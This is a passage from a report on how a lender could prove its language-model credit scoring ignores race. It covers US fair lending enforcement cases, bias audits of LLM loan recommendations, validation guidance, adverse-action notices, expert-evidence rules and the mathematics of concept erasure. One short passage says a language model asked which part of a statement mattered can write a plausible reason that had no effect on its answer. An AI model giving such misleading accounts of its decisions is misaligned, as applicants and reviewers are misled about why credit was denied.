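The 2009 procedures also list disparate impact as a method of proof, but the agencies have stopped looking for it. The OCC removed it from its handbook on July 14, 2025, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) removed it from its examination manual in August, according to a senators' letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) deleted it from its guide as of August 29, according to Reg Report's *‘Disparate impact’ being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes* (2025). The NCUA also told examiners to stop requesting credit unions' internal analyses of disparate impact.

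Examiners can still use both file comparisons and regression to look for disparate treatment. The FDIC also added new warning signs for redlining, steering and discriminatory marketing, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Removes Disparate Impact from Fair Lending Reviews*. The CFPB went further than the bank regulators, saying in a memo issued before the April 2025 executive order that it would not pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". On February 25, 2026, Democratic senators urged the bank and credit union regulators to reinstate the deleted passages on disparate impact, according to Orrick's *Democratic senators urge agencies to reinstate disparate impact liability references* (2026).

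These changes alter how examiners can use a statistical gap. An examiner looking for disparate impact could start with the gap and ask the lender to justify the policy behind it. For disparate treatment, the gap is only a reason to suspect that the lender considered race, so the statistical controls matter more and the lender has more room to offer another explanation.

### The Apple Card investigation

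New York's Department of Financial Services carried out one of the best-known reviews of an algorithmic lender. In November 2019, a software entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. Goldman Sachs issued the card, and its model did not receive applicants' sex.

The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. It had analyzed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and concluded that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes. It had also reviewed the bank's policies and model, and interviewed people who had complained. In those people's cases, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, income, existing debts and missed payments.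 Many of the couples had assumed that sharing finances entitled them to the same credit limit, but a spouse who is only an authorized user of the other's card builds a weaker credit history.

The department thus accepted the combination of a statistical comparison across all applicants, a model that did not use the prohibited basis as an input, and specific reasons for the disputed decisions. It did not accept the missing input as sufficient on its own, and it criticized the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Specific reasons would be much harder to give for a language model's decisions. Goldman Sachs could point to a missed payment in a credit file, but a lender whose model scored a paragraph of text would have to establish which parts of the paragraph affected the score.

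### The Upstart monitorship

A dispute over the online lending platform Upstart began with a form of matched-pair test. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in the college they had attended. The graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than the graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method. The comparison showed that the college affected the price, but a handful of hypothetical borrowers could not show how the model treated Black applicants in general.

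In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax review its model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It estimated applicants' race, measured gaps in approvals and prices, and looked for alternative models that would narrow them. It found a gap in approval rates for Black applicants large enough to justify the search for alternatives, but this finding did not mean that Upstart had broken the law.

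The monitorship ended with the monitor and Upstart disagreeing over how to judge alternative models. The monitor considered a less discriminatory model a realistic substitute if its accuracy fell within the margin of error of the original model's estimated accuracy. Upstart objected that even a small expected loss of accuracy could have real costs. More than three years of access to the model had produced measurements the two sides could discuss, but they had not agreed on a rule for when a lender must switch models.

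### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest. According to the attorney general, Earnest's underwriting model had used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The company had also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card.

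No court ruled on the claims, so the settlement is evidence of what one enforcement agency regarded as a failure of proof. The attorney general objected that Earnest used the default-rate variable and had not tested its models for disparate impact. Proof that the model had never used race would not have answered either objection.

### How lenders test their own models

Public cases like these are rare, and most testing is private. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of the nonprofit Upturn, draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this testing. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team. These teams usually start by reviewing the model's input variables, and some sort the variables into green, yellow and red lists. They then measure gaps in outcomes for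 the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans.

The teams differed on what counts as a worrying gap. Many used the ratio of approval rates between groups, or the difference between groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores. One lender compared the gap in predicted defaults with the gap in past defaults, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap was no larger. Regulators had never prescribed a measure, but they had published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, a method the interviewees described as an industry standard.

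Many lenders that find a gap search for a less discriminatory model. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which a team removes one input variable, retrains the model and checks its accuracy and the gap, then repeats this for the next variable. A few lenders generate thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the original's. Suppose the original has an AUC of 0.750 and approves one group at 78% of the other's rate, while an alternative has an AUC of 0.745 and a ratio of 86%. A lender with a 1% tolerance would adopt the alternative, but one that accepts no loss would reject it. One vendor complained that lenders let their models deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining them, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a gap.

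Drop-one analysis is of little use for a language model that receives an applicant's statement as one input variable, because dropping that variable removes the whole statement. Suppressing an internal feature lets the team remove less. The model with that feature suppressed would then be one more candidate in the search, and the team would still have to measure its accuracy and its effect on approvals.

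The interviewees said they did this work mainly because examiners expected it. A lawyer at one lender said the company searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of being sued. Examiners visit regularly and can ask for records of a search, whereas applicants must suspect discrimination before they sue. The same incentive also limited the work. Several lenders tested only for race and sex because regulators had not objected, and some searched mainly to have something to show regulators. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and collected their data before the CFPB deleted the effects test. Now that federal examiners no longer ask about disparate impact, lenders have less reason to look for alternative models, unless a state requires it.

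### Bowen and colleagues' audit of language models

A language model can score the same application twice, with only the signal of race changed. Examiners can only approximate this comparison with real files. In the OCC's handbook, "matched-pair testing" means sending people to a bank as prospective applicants, and their manner and questions will never be quite the same. Bank of England researchers have also used matched pairs.

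Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed example in lending, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then recommended whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Their regression included a separate constant for each original application, so it compared only versions of the same application. Income, debts and property value could not explain a gap in the recommendations, because they were identical across those versions.

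The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labeling an applicant as Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were larger for riskier loans. In slides for a January conference, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) estimated that a Black borrower with a below-average score would pay about $34,500 in extra interest over 30 years. Hispanic applicants faced smaller gaps, and the researchers found no significant difference between men and women.

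A lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so the researchers also signaled it indirectly:

| Signal of race | Change in approval rate | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Applicant's name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City of residence | −0.3 points (not significant) | +0.06 points |

Names and cities also carry other information, such as likely wealth. The researchers held the applicant's income and credit score constant, but the model may still have reacted to other things it associated with a city besides its residents' race. The explicit label is therefore the clearest evidence that race itself changed the answer, though the name test is closer to what a real lender would face.

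All eight models in the audit, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, while the approval results varied. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, often objecting to the inclusion of race. A lender that counted only completed answers would miss this difference. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A lender can reuse the audit's design on any model it can query, including a closed one.

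Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt removed the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law worked less well. These results are a useful benchmark for suppression, which takes more effort and requires access to the model's internals. If one sentence in the prompt works as well as suppression in matched pairs, a lender needs another reason to prefer suppression.

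The researchers also argue that risk did not justify the higher rates, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on their loans at similar rates. This evidence is weaker than the rest. In their sample of 1,000 approved loans, the estimated difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the data are consistent with Black borrowers falling behind anywhere from about 7 points less often to 9 points more often than white borrowers. This uncertainty does not affect the matched-pair result, because a lender may not use race even when it predicts default.

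### What a null result shows

Suppose the hypothetical lender runs 300 matched pairs and no decision changes. The lender can then say, with 95% confidence, that race changes no more than about 1% of decisions. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent pairs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For a lender with 40,000 applications a year, that would still allow up to about 400 decisions that depended on race.

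Dividing 3 by the number of pairs approximates the limit. A limit of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 pairs with no changes. Testing that many is easy with a model, but the limit applies only to applications like those in the test. If the 300 pairs are a random sample and only 30 involve applicants near the approval cutoff, the limit for those marginal applicants is about 9.5%. Examiners concentrate on marginal files for the same reason.

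The effects that Bowen and colleagues measured suggest how often such a test would miss a real effect. If changing the name altered 1.3% of decisions, 300 pairs would show no change only about 2% of the time. If changing the city altered 0.3%, they would show none about 41% of the time. The lender can detect smaller effects by comparing scores instead of decisions, because a score can change without crossing the cutoff. In the audit, the city had no significant effect on approvals but a clear one on interest rates.

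A null result about an average is even weaker evidence. If a Black-sounding name turns six approvals into denials and six denials into approvals in 300 pairs, the two approval rates are identical, although the name changed the decision in 4% of the pairs. The lender should report how many decisions changed in each direction as well as the average difference. It should also run some identical applications twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same text, and some of the observed changes may be due to chance.

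With the "no bias" instruction, the remaining gap in approvals was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.83), but that does not prove there was no gap. If the margin of error was about the same as in the main test, a true gap of about one percentage point in either direction would still fit the data.

### Equal outcomes and non-use

A lender can produce equal outcomes by using race. Suppose a cutoff of 50 on a risk score approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If the lender sets a more generous cutoff for Black applicants, it can approve 60% of both groups. A reviewer who compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong, even though the lender treated applicants differently because of race. If the lender keeps a single cutoff, its decisions do not depend directly on race, but the gap of 15 percentage points remains.

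A model may still have used race even if a regression finds no racial gap after controlling for credit factors. For example, it might lower the scores of applicants with Black-sounding names and raise those of applicants who mention a historically Black college. If the two effects cancel out, the regression finds no gap, even though race-related signals changed many individual scores. Conversely, a gap may remain even if the model did not use race, because the analyst lacks data on a legitimate factor that the lender considered.

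Matched pairs come closest to testing whether a model ignores a protected trait such as race, because they show whether changing a signal of that trait changes the model's answer when the rest of the application stays the same. But they test only the signals the lender changes. If an applicant writes about her sorority sisters from Spelman, replacing her name with a white-sounding one leaves the strongest signal of her race in both versions. The score may stay the same because the model ignores race, or because it relies on the reference to Spelman. The lender would have to change the college as well, and decide which other details should change with it.

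## Model validation and explanations as evidence

Matched-pair tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs, but a validator can also examine its design, training data and track record. Bank supervisors have published joint guidance on model validation since 2011. They wrote it with forecasting errors and financial losses in mind, so only part of it applies when a lender wants to prove a claim about race.

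### What SR 26-2 asks of a bank's models

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

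A validator checks a model's conceptual soundness by reviewing the developers' assumptions, the data they selected and the tests they ran. Theory helps with this on a scorecard, where a missed payment should lower the score, and a validator who finds that it raises the score knows something is wrong. Theory is much less useful for explaining why a language model should react to one phrasing and not another. Where theory is of little use, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

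That phrase gives a lender a slim basis for putting evidence about internal features into a validation file. The agencies name no method and give no standard for telling a good interpretability measure from a bad one. When credit modelers say "interpretability," they usually mean tools that estimate how much each input variable added to a score.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 6% of the borrowers in a score band will default within a year and 9% do, the validator has found an error, and the lender may need to recalibrate or rebuild the model. The validator cannot check a claim about whether race lowered an applicant's score this way, because no later event reveals the answer. The lender has to create a case with a known answer, for example by training a copy of the model to penalize Black applicants and seeing whether its test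 for race detects the penalty.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Afterwards, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or the market change. The agencies also warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and they say a bank doing so should consider further analysis.

All of this work needs what the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organization to get the model changed. The hypothetical lender might struggle to find such people on its staff. If the only employees who understand the model's representations are the engineers who found the race direction, they would be reviewing their own work. The lender could hire outsiders, but it would still have to oversee them.

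The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, but they still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Suppressing the model's internal features requires more access than the bank needs for that understanding.

SR 26-2 has two limits as a standard of proof for fair lending. The agencies define "model risk" as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general. A model that predicts defaults well and makes money could therefore pass validation even if it relies on race. The guidance is also not enforceable. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization", although the agencies can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices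 caused by poor model risk management. A validation report may therefore make a lender's evidence more credible, but it cannot excuse discrimination.

### The exclusion of generative AI

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending messages or moving money with little human direction. The agencies left both out because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and wrote that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. SR 26-2 still covers other kinds of AI model.

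A small design change could move the hypothetical lender's system across this line. If a small added component computes the score, the system writes no text, so the lender could argue that it is not generative. If the engineers instead ask the same model to write out a score, such as "62", the system is generative in the ordinary sense. Race could influence the score through much the same internal calculations in both designs, and the agencies have not said which side of the line either design falls on.

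In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a May note from the law firm Goodwin, still described the request as forthcoming. The agencies appear not to have published it by early December.

Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) summarizes a June Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks in routine examinations to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. According to the report, supervisors asked about vendors, client data, human oversight and whether the bank could shut a system down. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American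 Banker, predicts that examiners will ask for a bank's testing framework and its effective challenge of generative AI, regardless of what the guidance leaves out. If so, banks will have to answer long-standing questions about testing and effective challenge without an agreed standard for a good answer.

State regulators have moved to fill part of the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

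### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a guide to the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from an executive order that uses the term for what federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC lists credit decisions among the uses its examiners may review. It also discloses that it prepared the framework with AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the result.

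The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to cybersecurity. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By this reasoning, a model that helps decide whether people get loans should face closer review than one that answers questions about branch hours.

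Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how the components might apply. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for and which data it may use. The range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is relevant to fair lending because a model could treat most applicants correctly and still rely on race in a few close cases.

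The OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. Under its framework, some principles of model risk management are instructive for generative AI, with adjustments for models that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. A bank with a suppression control could therefore file its evidence under the familiar headings of testing, documentation, and internal audit and independent challenge, which the OCC groups together as "assurance".

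A bank would not know how much evidence is enough. The OCC's supervisory framework is a resource for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the OCC plans to update it regularly. An examiner could accept a suppression test one year and reject it the next without contradicting the framework.

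Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC had not addressed the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and had left banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. Phillip Basil, one of the group's directors, said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk.

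The point about boards seems overstated, since Morrison Foerster describes a component under which the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and receive information on important uses. The wording makes these steps optional, however. The charge of inconsistency also has some support. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, but the law firm's summary of the same component describes the board and senior management establishing one. The complaint about fair lending is the most serious for a lender seeking a standard of proof, because reminding a bank that the law still applies does not tell it what evidence would show compliance.

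In an August submission to House Democrats, Better Markets (2026) had also objected to the exclusion in SR 26-2, arguing that it leaves banks to govern "the highest-risk, least-understood systems with no rulebook" and asking regulators to reverse it.

### Reasons for a denial

Lenders have a separate duty to explain individual decisions, which the CFPB's 2026 rule left in place. When a lender denies credit or takes certain other unfavorable steps, together called "adverse action", ECOA entitles the applicant to the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, the lender must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It is not enough to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards.

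Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it sounds odd, but it need not explain why a factor counts against applicants. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has a passing mark of 120 and an applicant gets 87:

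| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 40 | 18 | 38 | 16 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 36 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 27 | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 18 | none | 21 | 1 |

Payment history is the first reason under both methods, but the second is length of credit history under one and debt under the other. Both notices would be lawful, so even for a simple scorecard, the reasons given depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

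A language model makes it harder to give an applicant a useful reason. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that a lender cannot just say "The AI said so." Giving "your statement" as the reason would tell the applicant almost nothing. Asking the model which part of the statement mattered is risky, because it can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its answer.

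The CFPB had taken the same view in two circulars. In May 2022, it wrote that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It cautioned that tools which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that a lender must be able to validate the approximation. In September 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item on the regulation's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of particular purchases would need to say more than "purchasing history".

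Neither circular was binding. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would be unwise to rely on any circular from those years. The statute and the regulation, not the circulars, require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons. Better Markets also makes this argument, and wants regulators to reject the claim that a model's complexity excuses a lender from giving reasons.

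Adverse-action reasons are limited as evidence about race because they cover only the factors that mattered most. A prohibited basis could be the fifth most important factor and never appear on a list of four. Lenders also write these reasons only for applicants they turn down or treat unfavorably. They are most useful to a reviewer who suspects a particular decision and wants to compare the stated reason with the file, much as examiners test a loan officer's explanation.

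### FinRegLab's test of explanation tools

The CFPB's warning about approximation raises the question of whether explanation tools identify the factors that drive a model's decisions. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, studied this with Stanford researchers in work first published in 2022. They built credit card underwriting models of varying complexity from credit bureau data. Seven companies then applied their own explanation tools to the models, and the researchers compared the results with those of open-source tools.

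A good explanation tool should identify variables that affect the predicted risk. To test this, the researchers changed the variables a tool had identified for a rejected applicant and recalculated the risk. If the tool was right, the risk should change more than it would after changing randomly chosen variables. Some tools passed this kind of test even on complex models, while others did much worse. No tool was best for every purpose, and the choices people made in applying a tool mattered as well as the underlying technique.

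Different tools often gave different reasons for the same decision, partly because credit variables overlap. A borrower close to the limit on every card has both a high balance and a high utilization rate, so one tool may list the balance and another the rate without either being badly wrong. The researchers also found that changing the few variables on a typical notice was often not enough to get a rejected applicant approved, so even a correct list of reasons may be poor advice for the applicant.

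The team also asked whether the tools could help lenders reduce gaps between groups. The tools could identify variables associated with a gap, but dropping those variables was a poor way to narrow it, as in the postcode example. Automated searches for alternative models did better.

These findings concern tables of credit data, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. But they give a reviewer reason not to accept an explanation just because its method is well respected. Lenders using the same technique can get better or worse answers, so someone has to check each application. The reviewer can do this by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the score moves, which is the same logic as suppression. FinRegLab (2026) wrote in an April fact sheet that machine learning can reduce both mistaken denials and loans to people who cannot repay, but that it may require new approaches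 to governance, compliance and validation.

### Rules in the UK and the EU

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on May 17, 2024. The statement covers banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Like the US agencies, the PRA expects independent validation, and each bank must make a senior manager accountable for its model risk framework. SS1/23 defines models more broadly than SR 26-2 does because the output may be qualitative, and it does not exclude generative AI. A language model that summarizes loan files for an underwriter could therefore fall under SS1/23 but outside SR 26-2.

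The EU has gone further and written duties into law. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, govern training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and ensure appropriate accuracy and robustness. Lenders must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using these systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move the date to December 2, 2027.

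EU applicants already have a right to an explanation under data protection law. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. A company could do this by saying, "With two more years at your job, you would have been approved." A statement that engineers removed a direction at the model's twentieth layer would not help the woman, even if the evidence behind it were strong.

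### How courts judge an expert's method

In a US federal court, a lender would normally present evidence about a model's internals through an expert witness, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test. The side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the court understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
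- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment in December 2023 spelled out this burden of proof, because some judges had been leaving questions of reliability to the jury.

Courts still judge a method by a list of factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. The Supreme Court meant the list to be flexible, so a new method can pass without satisfying every factor. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the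 conclusion is too large. An expert who cited published experiments on a different language model to prove a claim about a lender's model would be open to that objection.

In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education Corp.* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the exclusion of evidence based on a homemade test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, claimed that Kaplan's credit checks screened out more Black job applicants than white ones. Kaplan had no records of applicants' race, so the agency's expert had five people judge it from driver's license photographs. The court described the method as "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself." The sample was also unrepresentative, since about 24% of the applicants in it had failed the credit check, compared with about 13% of the whole pool.

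The agency lost without the court deciding whether Kaplan's policy discriminated. If a court likewise excluded a lender's suppression evidence, the lender would have no usable proof that its model did not use race, even though no court had ruled that it did. Even if the court admitted the evidence under Rule 702, the other side could cross-examine the lender's expert and call its own, and the jury could believe either.

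The federal judiciary has also proposed a rule, Rule 707, that would hold computer output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. It published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the judiciary's usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. It would matter to a lender that submitted a printout of scores with and without suppression and called nobody to explain it.

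Examiners and validators do not have to follow Rule 702. They can accept rough evidence because they can ask more questions later, while a judge has to rule on what the parties bring. A lender that wants one set of tests to serve all these reviewers should design the tests for use in court from the start.

### Six review requirements

No regulator or court has published a standard for evidence about a language model's internal features. The six requirements below combine what reviewers have asked of older kinds of evidence. Some of those older kinds do not meet all six, and reviewers have accepted them in combination, as New York's financial regulator did in the Apple Card investigation. It would be unfair to expect suppression to meet all six alone, but a lender should know which requirements call for other evidence.

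1. The proof addresses the legal question. Rule 702 asks whether testimony helps to decide a disputed fact. Evidence that a model ignored race may help to answer a charge of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact like the case against Earnest.

2. The proof covers every route of influence. The OCC's "could not have learned" standard for bank staff is a precedent. For a language model, the routes include every signal of race in the text, alone or in combination with other details. An employee who overrides the score is a route outside the model.

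3. The proof has a known error rate. Courts ask about this directly, and outcomes analysis gives validators a similar measure for predictions. A lender should know how often its test would miss a real effect of race and how often it would report one that does not exist.

4. Someone has tested the proof on the lender's own task. Regulation B has a similar requirement for purchased scoring systems, and Rule 702 requires a reliable application to the facts of the case. A direction that captures race in short biographies may work differently in explanations of missed payments. The test should include applicants near the approval cutoff.

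5. Independent people can repeat the proof. Effective challenge depends on experts who did not build the model, and Upstart's monitor could take its own measurements because the company gave it access. For suppression, an outsider would need the exact model, the direction, the layer, the test applications and the code. The outsider should also be free to look for a race direction by another method, since rerunning the lender's code would only reproduce its mistakes.

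6. The proof still holds after changes. Supervisors expect monitoring because applicants, products and models change. A new version of the language model may represent race differently, and even a revised application form could introduce signals that the engineers never tested. The lender needs to decide in advance which changes require a new test, and keep records that show which version of the model and of the control scored each applicant.

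## What the mathematics of suppression guarantees

A lender that runs matched pairs can only estimate how often its test would miss an effect of race. For some suppression methods, however, researchers have proved what remains in the representation afterwards. These proofs depend on conditions that a credit model may not meet.

### Finding a direction and projecting it out

An engineer can compute a race direction from the difference between group averages. This example uses representations of three numbers, though real ones are much longer. Suppose the average representation is (4, 1, 2) for applications that signal a Black applicant and (1, 1, −2) for those that signal a white one. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

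To remove this direction from a representation h, the engineer's code computes:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The term v·h is the component of h along v. For an applicant with h = (2, 5, 1), it equals 2. The code subtracts 2v and gets h′ = (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose component along v is zero. Engineers call this projecting out the direction. It turns both group averages into (1.6, 1, −1.2), so they no longer differ.

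Setting the component to zero can harm the model if zero is far from the values that later layers normally receive. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, a study of hiring decisions, found that zeroing left some models, such as Google's Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers. The alternative is to replace the component with a constant, m:

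h′ = h − (v·h)v + mv

Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint between the two groups' averages. In the example, the average components are 4 and −1, so the midpoint is 1.5. The average over all applicants differs from the midpoint if the groups differ in size. With 15% Black applicants, it would be −0.25. Either choice gives every applicant the same component, but the two may produce different scores, so the lender should record which one it used.

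### Repeated projection and sparse-autoencoder resets

An engineer can also project out the direction given by a probe's weights. This direction usually differs somewhat from the difference between averages, so some of that difference remains and a new probe can find it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed repeating the step. Its method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the directions the classifier relied on, and trains another classifier on the result.

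Each round of INLP removes more of the representation, including parts unrelated to the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method removed only 17 dimensions.

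A sparse autoencoder approximates a representation as a sum of active units, each with a strength a and a direction d. To change one unit's strength from a to c, the engineer computes:

h′ = h + (c − a)d

Suppose a unit responds to historically Black colleges and has a strength of 3 for the applicant who attended Spelman. To reset it to 0, the engineer subtracts 3d from the original representation, where d is the unit's direction. Everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place, including useful information and any signal of race. Resetting the unit also changes nothing for an applicant for whom it is already inactive, even if that applicant's representation has a component along d.

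### LEACE's theorem

Belrose and colleagues proved exactly when a representation hides a concept from linear predictors. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The predictor is trained to minimize a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers are convex.

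According to the theorem, no linear predictor of the group can beat the best constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if every group has the same average representation. Researchers call this condition linear guardedness. A constant prediction gives every applicant the same probability of being Black, such as 15%.

A short proof shows that equal averages are sufficient. For any linear predictor, replacing each applicant's prediction with the average prediction for that applicant's group cannot increase the average penalty, because the loss is convex. If the groups have equal average representations, they also have equal average predictions, so this replacement gives everyone the same prediction. Some constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.

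Equal averages are also necessary. If they differ, an engineer can start from the best constant prediction and add a very small weight along the difference between the averages. This moves each group's predictions slightly toward the correct answer on average, which lowers the logarithmic loss.

### How LEACE changes the representation

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the method that meets this condition with the smallest average squared change to the representation. It first rescales the data so that all directions vary equally and none are correlated. It then finds the part that is correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two groups, the formula reduces to:

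h′ = h − [Δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) ÷ (Δ·Σ⁻¹Δ)] Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The part in square brackets estimates how much of the race signal this applicant's representation contains, and the formula subtracts that much of Δ.

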